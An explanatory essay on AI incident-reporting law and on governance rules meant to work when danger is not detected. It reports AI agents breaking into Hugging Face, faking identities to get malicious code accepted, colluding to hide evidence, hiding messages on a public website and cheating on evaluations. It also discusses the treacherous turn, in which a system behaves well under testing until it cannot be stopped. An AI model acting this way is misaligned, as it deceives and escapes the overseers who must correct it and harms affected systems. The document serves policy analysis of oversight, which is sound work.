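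The EU's wording makes a stronger case for reporting the break-in, because it covers harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law even when no one is injured. It is still debatable whether the break-in caused enough of either to qualify. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. The Code gives a clearer reason to report, since it names cyberattacks and OpenAI signed it. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that a spokesperson confirmed OpenAI's notification on 23 July. The Commission could not fine anyone for failing to report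 until ten days later.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some dispute the Act's reach now that the AI Office is looking into both companies' incidents. According to Hardwareluxx, the main reason is that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and this affects the EU market.

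Bastians and Herbosch warn that the EU duty may not cover future incidents, and its wording leaves several gaps. The exemption for testing would be a much stronger defence in a case involving only an unreleased model, whereas one of the two models behind the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already OpenAI's public flagship. An agent that tried to break in and failed would have caused no harm to report. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has made no promise about cyberattacks, so it could argue that a data theft causing no injury or lasting damage was not serious.

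OpenAI's conduct suggests that the reporting duty can be read narrowly. Besides the RubyGems incident, it did not report one in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be applying the duty only to its worst cases.

A missing report is less of an obstacle in Europe than in California, because the AI Office can request information without one. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some covered the security of developers' models, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models in use. The Office can also evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Arnold and Llerena want US agencies to have investigative powers too, since officials often won't know what to ask for until something has gone wrong.

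### Proposals to report more

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law the company had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that the company wants the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. One expert told Fortune that such rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. That may be true, but the proposal addresses a real weakness, because companies can report only the incidents they detect.

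*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends changing the definitions so that developers report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering near misses would have removed California's reason for excluding the break-in, and covering incidents during evaluation would settle the European argument about testing. The brief also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases and for rules on what data developers must keep.

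The number of reports would depend heavily on what counts as a near miss. Any regulator could handle Anthropic's three intrusions in more than 140,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. But METR found that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and a duty to report every such attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. Arnold and Llerena suggest a better test, whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An unexpected behaviour would qualify at first, but companies could stop reporting it once people understood it, so the list of reportable behaviours would shrink as well as grow. Keeping the list current requires an agency that can revise the rules without waiting for a new law.

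Wider reporting duties can also discourage testing, because a developer that must report whatever its risk assessments find can avoid reporting by testing less if nobody sets a minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly.

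California published its own recommendations on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News. An expert group convened by the governor called for wider incident reporting, state safety standards and the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Wider reporting would cover events like the break-in only if legislators dropped or greatly lowered the requirement of injury or mass damage.

Congress could also remove the state rules. According to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a federal bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and impose federal duties instead. The post points out that nothing in the bill made the override depend on the federal duties, so if a court struck those duties down, the states would still be unable to enforce their own laws.

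### What companies must disclose without an incident

Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft or tampering. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds similar requirements in most of the rules it examined, though companies can often redact parts of what they publish.

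The approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify" depends on government checks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, identifies company decisions that are hard to check: what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Nobody requires companies to disclose these as decisions. Two developers could publish equally detailed frameworks even though one stops testing after a week and the other after three months. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies which to make.

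Some companies also don't disclose what the law already requires. In August, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the detailed summaries of their models' training material that the AI Act requires.

*Whose Risks Count?* offers the best available evidence on what companies disclose when the law lets them choose which risks to report. It covers a different mandate, the US rule that listed companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in them. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could see whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

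For half of the incidents, companies never disclosed the type of risk involved. They disclosed it, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, such as inaccurate output or security flaws, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to news media and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings had already disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk that no Alphabet filing disclosed before or after.

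The habits of a few companies don't explain the gap. Companies had disclosed only 1% of the social system harms beforehand, whereas chance alone predicted 29% when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that a person harmed by discrimination or a privacy violation can complain or sue, which makes the harm a cost to the company, while harm to the public at large rarely gives any one person a claim.

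Disclosure has improved, but unevenly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since. Readers also learn little from the filings about actual failures. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its risk disclosure to mention the specific technology or harm.

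The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and securities filings are not safety reports. California's SB 53 avoids part of the problem by naming the risks that developers must address, so a company can't leave out biological weapons because investors don't care about them. But whether a company discloses a harm that isn't on the list depends on its own interest in doing so. The EU Code's list is a little wider than California's because it includes harmful manipulation.

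### Harms that no reporting duty reaches

Even with near misses and internal use included, some harms would stay outside every duty described above:

- The gradual loss of a professional skill is missing from California's list of catastrophic risks, and it would rarely amount to any of the four harms in the EU definition.
- A chatbot that left a million people slightly more isolated might not seriously harm the health of any one of them. The EU definition refers to serious harm to "a person's health", so small harms to many people don't add up to a serious incident.
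- Lost readers and a weaker press, as in the Turkish case, involve no injury and no irreversible failure of infrastructure. A report would be due in the EU only if someone could point to a specific breach of fundamental-rights law.
- When several companies' pricing algorithms react to each other and prices rise, each system may be working as intended. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumed a single system and a single occurrence.

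The OECD's wording could include most of these, since a "circumstance" can last for years and the harm can be indirect. But a legal duty based on that wording wouldn't help much. A developer whose product had contributed a little to the decline of a profession would have no particular event or date to report and no way to separate its share of the harm from its competitors', so a regulator would learn little from its reports.

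## The case that the danger may never appear as a clear event

Capability thresholds and reporting duties both depend on someone recognizing a danger in time. Critics give three reasons to doubt that this will happen. People may see a sign and disagree about what it means. A misaligned system may behave well until nobody can stop it. Or people may lose control through a long run of ordinary decisions, none of which looks like a failure. Critics often make these arguments together, but evidence against one may not weaken the other two.

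### Disagreement about what a sign means

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, opens *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

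In Yudkowsky's explanation, each student tries to look calm to avoid seeming frightened, and takes the others' calm as reassurance. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

He argues that nothing will play this role for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. There may well be smoke, but it "is always going to be arguable." When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than they had thought. They can make the same choice after any later success. Even the people closest to a technology can misread the signs. According to the essay, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty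 years away, and he helped achieve it two years later.

Asking experts when to worry may not help much either. In a survey of AI researchers that Yudkowsky cites, the forecast depended heavily on the wording of the question. The combined estimate for an even chance of machines outperforming people was 121 years when the question was about every occupation, but 44 years when it was about every task. One explanation for part of the gap, from the LessWrong discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, is that the group asked about occupations had just given dates for several individual ones, and may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later than any of them.

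A warning shot is a visible AI failure that does no catastrophic harm and that people expect to alert others to a larger danger. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) calls it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." His example is Sydney, a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and threatened users. Some people saw an early sign of dangerous AI, while others saw a funny bug that Microsoft could patch. Because nothing terrible happened, the facts fitted both views. A person who promises to worry after the first warning shot therefore hasn't specified which events would make them worry.

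Even a real disaster might not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a terrorist used AI to make a devastating biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real problem was the terrorist, and that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. The supplement is less absolute than the 2017 essay, since it answers its title question with "maybe".

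The fire alarm comparison has a weakness, because real fire alarms often fail to produce the effect Yudkowsky describes. Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing, and people sitting with calm actors still stayed in the room. She thinks societies usually respond to dangers more slowly and messily. Evidence builds up, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to join them. In her view, fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

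A commenter on LessWrong adds that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them to, so a signal might work if people agreed on it and rehearsed their response beforehand. If-then commitments are an attempt to do this. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an agreed signal can still be open to dispute, since the result depended on how METR scored cheating. But Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place without anyone having shown that the risk was high, so people can sometimes act on inconclusive signs of danger, at least when acting is not too burdensome.

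If an ambiguous event brought people who had disagreed closer together, that would be evidence against the interpretation argument. To check this, they would have to say beforehand what they would conclude from each outcome. *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, a LessWrong post, explains why this is fair to ask. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 30%, thinks a model is equally likely to pass or fail a certain test next year, and would lower the estimate to 25% if it failed. To be consistent, they must raise it to 35% if the model passes, because the average of the two has to equal today's estimate. They can't keep it at 30% after a pass on the grounds that the test was easy. If sceptics and worriers recorded such numbers and their estimates then moved closer together after a harmless failure, the failure would have worked as a warning shot.

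### A system that behaves well until it can succeed

The concealment argument says that a capable system may give no warning signs, so it doesn't depend on how people interpret them. Suppose a system has aims that its developers would reject. If it acts on those aims while people can still correct it, they will retrain it or shut it down, but if it behaves well, it keeps its position and people trust it with more. The sensible strategy is to cooperate until people can no longer stop it. Researchers call the change in behaviour at that point the treacherous turn.

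In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains how training could produce such a system without anyone intending it. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to gain it. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a system that simply wants to do the job. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He suggests that, because training changes a system in small steps, the system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to pretend.

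If a system can pretend to be safe, good test results are very weak evidence that it is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has harmful aims. If a model with such aims would visibly misbehave in half of all tests, and a safe model never would, ten clean tests reduce the chance to about 0.01%. If a model with harmful aims always behaves well during testing, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

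Christiano expects that systems would sometimes fail badly along the way, and that people would understand the general problem but find it expensive to fix, so they might wait for a clear warning shot. If companies also correct small failures well, he argues, there may never be a medium-sized one. He suggests that the final failure would come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society was least able to recover. That failure would probably be very visible, but it would come too late to be useful as a warning.

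The most common reply is that AI capabilities arrive unevenly. A system may be excellent at writing code and poor at judging whether it will get caught, so weak or lopsided systems should misbehave and fail long before a strong one succeeds. Events in 2026 strongly support this reply, because several systems misbehaved before it was safe for them to do so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other agents invented identities to get malicious code accepted, and Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of its misbehaviour.

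However, these are only the cases that someone noticed and disclosed. Anthropic found its three intrusions only when it went back over old test runs. There may have been no others, but if the review caught only one in ten, there were probably about thirty, and we can't tell which from the count alone. The count is also likely to be skewed toward clumsy systems, since it would miss any that hid their behaviour well.

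This counter-reply is reasonable, but it can make the concealment argument impossible to refute. If misbehaviour counts as evidence that AI is dangerous, and good behaviour counts as evidence that it is hiding something, no observation could be reassuring. People who make the argument should say what evidence would change their minds.

Researchers could test whether hidden aims can be detected by deliberately training some models to have one, mixing them with ordinary models, and asking a separate team to find them. If the team found nearly all of them, and kept doing so as the models became more capable, that would be strong evidence against the argument, though not conclusive, since a planted aim may be easier to find than one that emerged during training. If models behaved no worse when they had good reason to think nobody was watching than they did in obvious tests, it would also be harder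 to believe that they were behaving well only for the testers.

### Losing control through sensible decisions

Danger could also build up gradually, even if no system is deceptive and no warning sign is ambiguous. The first half of Christiano's essay describes a world in which AI gets very good at whatever people can easily measure. Reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and raising people's stated satisfaction is easier than improving their lives. The harder AI pursues these measures, the less they reflect what people wanted. People fix the problems for a while, but eventually the fixes also depend on systems they don't understand. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

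Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI causes one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses interact and weaken society until it collapses after a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived. She compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

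*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing a danger without any event. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, people can still vote and choose what to buy, but the institutions have less reason to respond to them. The economy could grow quickly while people's share of influence over it shrank, and the growing prosperity would hide that loss.

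Kulveit and colleagues think that even if people noticed the danger, they would struggle to coordinate a response, because companies that gain from automation would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. As a result, much of the work of managing it has to happen when society is already absorbing the technology.

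### Five years of handing over decisions

Suppose the supermarket chains in some country hand over to AI the decisions about which farms to buy from, how much to order and what to pay. The table shows the change over five years and lists the nearest thing to a danger signal for each year.

| Year | What changes | Why it seems sensible | Nearest thing to a danger signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI suggests every order and a human buyer approves it | Less food goes to waste | None |
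| 2 | Buyers check only the largest 5% of orders | They had been rejecting just one suggestion in 200 | A store receives ten times too much lettuce |
| 3 | Chains lay off most buyers, colleges stop training new ones, and farms start using AI to sell | AI is cheaper and works at any hour | Layoff notices |
| 4 | The software fails for two days and shelves are half empty, so the chains sign up a second AI supplier | This is faster and cheaper than rehiring buyers | The outage |
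| 5 | The government asks the chains to buy from more small farms, and the AI meets the target by ordering from small firms that resell produce from large ones | The official figure improves and prices stay low | None, because the chains met the target |

No capability threshold would apply in any of these years. Thresholds concern abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, and the ordering software could run on a model far from having them. California's reporting law wouldn't apply either, because nobody was hurt, no catastrophe occurred, and the developer never lost control of its model, which did what the chains bought it to do.

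The outage in year 4 comes closest to the EU definition of a serious incident. But even if regulators counted food distribution as critical infrastructure, the two-day disruption wasn't irreversible. A rule that covered near misses might produce a report. But the report would probably describe a software failure, and the obvious remedy, a second AI supplier, would leave the chains more dependent on AI.

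A chain can't easily opt out on its own. Suppose it earns a profit of 3% of sales, and its rivals use AI to cut their costs by 2% of sales and lower their prices by the same amount. If the chain keeps its human buyers and matches those prices, its profit falls to 1%. Training is also hard to restore, because few students will prepare for a job they expect to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment."

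By year 5 the executives are still legally in charge and could order the software switched off, but few people would still know how to supply the stores without it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano predicted that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world and would not want them reversed. Even if the AI systems did not object, the supermarkets would meet resistance from farms that have rebuilt their sales around AI and from shoppers who like the prices.

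The example shows that this kind of change could escape every existing rule, but it gives little evidence of how likely or harmful the change is. Many people would call year 5 an improvement. A single country could also reverse the change by training new buyers for a year or two and paying more for food in the meantime. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires the same change to happen in many sectors at once, so that the ministry that would order the reversal and the colleges that would train the buyers also depend on AI.

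Unevenness is also an objection to this argument. Sectors and countries will hand over decisions at different speeds, and a bad outage in one could warn the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out another weakness. Gradual accounts assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If the losses caused a recession or a political revolt, progress might well slow, and the cause would be easy to see.

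Kasirzadeh's own scenario, set in 2040, includes plenty of visible trouble, such as attacks on power grids and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. However, people in it might not notice how fragile the whole society has become. She therefore offers weaker support than Kulveit and colleagues for the claim that the danger will never appear as an event, but she gives a good reason to think that people could see every event and still misjudge the overall danger.

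The gradualness argument would be much weaker if organisations regularly took decisions back from AI after disappointing results, without a disaster forcing them to. In the example, that would mean chains rehiring buyers after the outage and staying in business. Economic statistics could provide broader evidence, though slow harm is difficult to trace through them. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If it were still near 60% once AI could do most office work as well as people, the economy would still need people, and the mechanism they fear would not have started there.

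## The case for rules that apply before any danger is detected

If some dangers give no usable warning, a rule triggered by a warning will miss them. The alternative is a duty, such as passing an outside audit or keeping a model off the internet during training, that applies whether or not anyone has seen a problem. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make the best-known argument for such rules in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, their reply to people who wanted strong evidence of a risk before any far-reaching regulation.

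### Who produces the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence is skewed, so a regulator who acts only on it will keep neglecting the same risks. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and had little commercial reason to. The companies that would face regulation also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta ranked among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

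A record of success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was lost in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Some evidence may never be written down, because lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later sway a jury.

The paper argues that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It illustrates this with unlabelled quotations, which are hard to tell apart, from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047.

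However, a sincere doubter would use much the same words as someone trying to delay. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The researchers also point out that the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't show that the article is wrong.

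The paper's distinction between two kinds of rule is more persuasive. Substantive rules limit what developers can do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules limit how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Ignorance about a risk can justify delaying a substantive rule, because the regulator may ban the wrong thing. But it's a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the rule produces the missing information. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registering models, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions it compared fully required independent risk assessments.

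In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) estimates that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He would rather companies use imperfect practices and keep revising them than wait for that understanding.

California shows how waiting for evidence can delay safeguards. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits from January 2026. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, Governor Newsom objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." Two years later, his own experts recommended mandatory outside checks. But the bill might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because its ban on risky uses exempted uses exclusively for training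 or reasonable evaluation.

### Duties that depend on size

The simplest standing rule applies to any developer above a certain size. SB 53, for example, requires only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Other proposals set the threshold by the computing power used to train a model. Companies already know these numbers, so officials can apply the rule without first seeing any danger.

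Casper and colleagues concede that a model's size is a rough proxy for danger, but argue that it may be the only workable test until governments can evaluate models well. If a process rule covers a harmless model by mistake, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues would want the costs and benefits weighed carefully before anyone used the same test to ban a model.

Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a harmless one. A revenue threshold would miss a new company that has billions of dollars from investors but no revenue. A computing threshold becomes less effective over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, then in two years developers could match a model at today's threshold with a ninth of the computing power, and the rule would not cover them.

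### Making the developer argue first

Most rules let developers go ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop them. With a safety case, developers must instead justify going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that they explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying to a given context, so a sound case for a public chatbot wouldn't cover the same model used inside a bank's computer systems.

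OpenAI came close to adopting this approach after the Hugging Face break-in. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

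1. The training team documents how it will keep the model's behaviour aligned with its developers' aims, isolate it from outside systems and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.
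4. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

The procedure still depends on a reviewer who can recognize a bad argument. Suppose three reviewers each miss a flawed case 40% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time. But they work for the same company and read the same documents. If they share a blind spot, the figure could be close to 40%. Extra vetoes also stop more safe work. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of safe runs, independently of the others, together they block about 27%.

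A safety case works best when evidence is missing, because the developer can't proceed without it, and much less well when the evidence is misleading. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would help its developer write a convincing case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines address this by telling developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and to block a run if this recognition passes a set level. This limit is a capability threshold, so it has the same weaknesses as other capability thresholds.

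OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. One reason, according to Karnofsky, is that risk assessment for a nuclear plant focuses on damage to the reactor core, whereas the risks people attribute to AI range from biased decisions to biological weapons.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November, according to OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before its public release. No law requires this system, so OpenAI can change it at any time.

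### Standards that outsiders check

A baseline standard applies to every developer, whether or not its model has misbehaved. OpenAI's current practice of training frontier models without live internet access could become one. The rule would restrain a model equally well whether or not it was hiding its aims, as long as the barrier held. In July, the agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had also believed was sealed. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems so that its staff can find the gaps first.

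Someone outside the company needs to check that it follows the standard. Illinois's SB 315 was the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence, according to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But neither law requires companies to use these assessors or auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

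The state's November report recommends closing that gap. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set minimum standards, and licensed organisations would turn them into tests, keep assessing large developers and give regulators unredacted findings. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that companies would have to prove that they comply, and that a court could stop any that couldn't from developing models further until they did. He strongly supports the plan but notes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every major developer in depth.

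Auditors who depend on companies for work may also hesitate to criticize them. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The article suggests that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them, and could revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence. An auditor with a guaranteed assignment would have less reason to please the company, though it might still hope to work there later.

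An evaluator working permanently inside an AI company might see a warning sign the day it appears, whereas a yearly auditor would read about it months later, if at all. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent auditors lasting access comparable to that of employees, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion article. OpenAI has since brought in evaluators whom the blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded." But even permanent evaluators rely on detection, and they have nothing to report if a danger gives no sign.

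### Limits on pace

Slowing AI development protects people even if nobody knows which danger is coming, as long as the extra time is used well. Paul Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that developers should slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down much more sharply later. He observes that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

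His argument depends on a forecast that AI will soon speed up AI research, perhaps within a year or two, rather than on catching a particular model doing something dangerous. People who reject the forecast will see little reason to accept the delay.

California's report proposes letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. This requirement would apply before any danger is detected, but the state could cap that share only if it judged the risk unacceptable.

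The cap would also be hard to write into law. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel AI research as something else unless the law defines it tightly. A percentage cap also wouldn't limit the total number of chips used for this research. A company with 100,000 chips and a 20% cap could use 20,000 of them. If it grew to 300,000 chips, it could use 60,000 under the same cap.

Companies could also agree on limits among themselves. In September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that the companies would negotiate and third parties would verify. KTVU reported that they presented it as a stopgap, not a substitute for legislation. Such a pact could ease the worry about rivals that led Anthropic to drop its implied promise to pause, but each company would need to see that the others were complying.

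The same problem arises between countries. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

### Shutdown orders and lawsuits

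California's proposed shutdown power is mostly a response to danger rather than a precaution. UA.News reports that to use it, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. A shutdown order would take effect at once, even if the developer challenged it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

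Every large developer would have a standing duty to have a tested shutdown plan and to look for ways it could fail, such as a model copying its weights elsewhere. That work could be useful whatever prompted the shutdown. But the power to order a shutdown would not help in the supermarket example from the previous section, where no threat is ever imminent.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, requires a victim to notice the harm, find the company responsible and connect the two. Companies that expect to pay may take more care, so liability can also prevent harm, but only the kinds they expect people to trace back to them. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. This would make carelessness easier to show, though a victim would normally still have to prove that it caused the harm.

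### Protections that work whatever the cause

Hackers, faulty programs and misaligned agents can all get into a computer through the same software flaw. If the computer's owner fixes the flaw, none of them can use it, and nobody has to work out which one was responsible for a break-in. General resilience of this kind avoids the attribution problem that the other rules have.

Rules that apply before any danger is detected can also protect against gradual change. In the supermarket example, the government could require chains to keep enough trained buyers to run for a month without the software. The buyers would be useful in an outage or a cyberattack, or if the software company went bankrupt, and the chains would keep some of their buying skill.

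Resilience still requires someone to find the weak points, and repairing them has drawbacks. Zvi reports that operators blamed some of November's computer failures on the need to patch systems quickly, though he seems to doubt that explanation. Resilience also does little against harms that need no weak point, such as a chatbot that leaves its users slightly more isolated.

### Which rules depend least on detection?

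The table ranks the rules from the least dependent on detection to the most.

| Rule | What someone still has to detect | What happens if they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| General resilience | Weak points in software or institutions | Those points stay exposed |
| Duties based on size | Computing power or revenue | A large developer escapes the duty |
| Fixed limit on pace | Computing power going to the restricted work | The developer moves faster than allowed |
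| Baseline standards with outside checks | A breach of the standard | The breach continues |
| Safety case | A flaw in the developer's argument | Unsafe work goes ahead |
| Permanent evaluators | Signs of trouble inside the company | Nobody steps in |
| Emergency shutdown order | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | The model keeps running |
| Liability | A harm, its cause and the company responsible | The company pays nothing |

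Enforcing the first four rules requires only checking a fact, not recognizing an AI danger, although whoever wrote the rules had to guess what would matter. Safety cases and the rules below them require someone to judge the danger itself, and a system that hides its aims could mislead that person. California's proposed cap on AI research ranks near the bottom, beside the shutdown order, because the state must first judge the risk unacceptable. A cap that applied from the first day would rank third.

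A rule that depends less on detecting danger isn't necessarily more effective. A duty to register large models requires almost no detection, but it prevents no harm by itself. Safety cases depend more on detection, but they could prevent far more harm if the reviewers were good.

### Costs, ageing and when to stop

Standing rules burden even systems that would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stricter security for its research systems has also caused significant costs and delays. Casper and colleagues argue that process rules are much less burdensome than these measures, and that the leading developers have already promised to take many of the steps.

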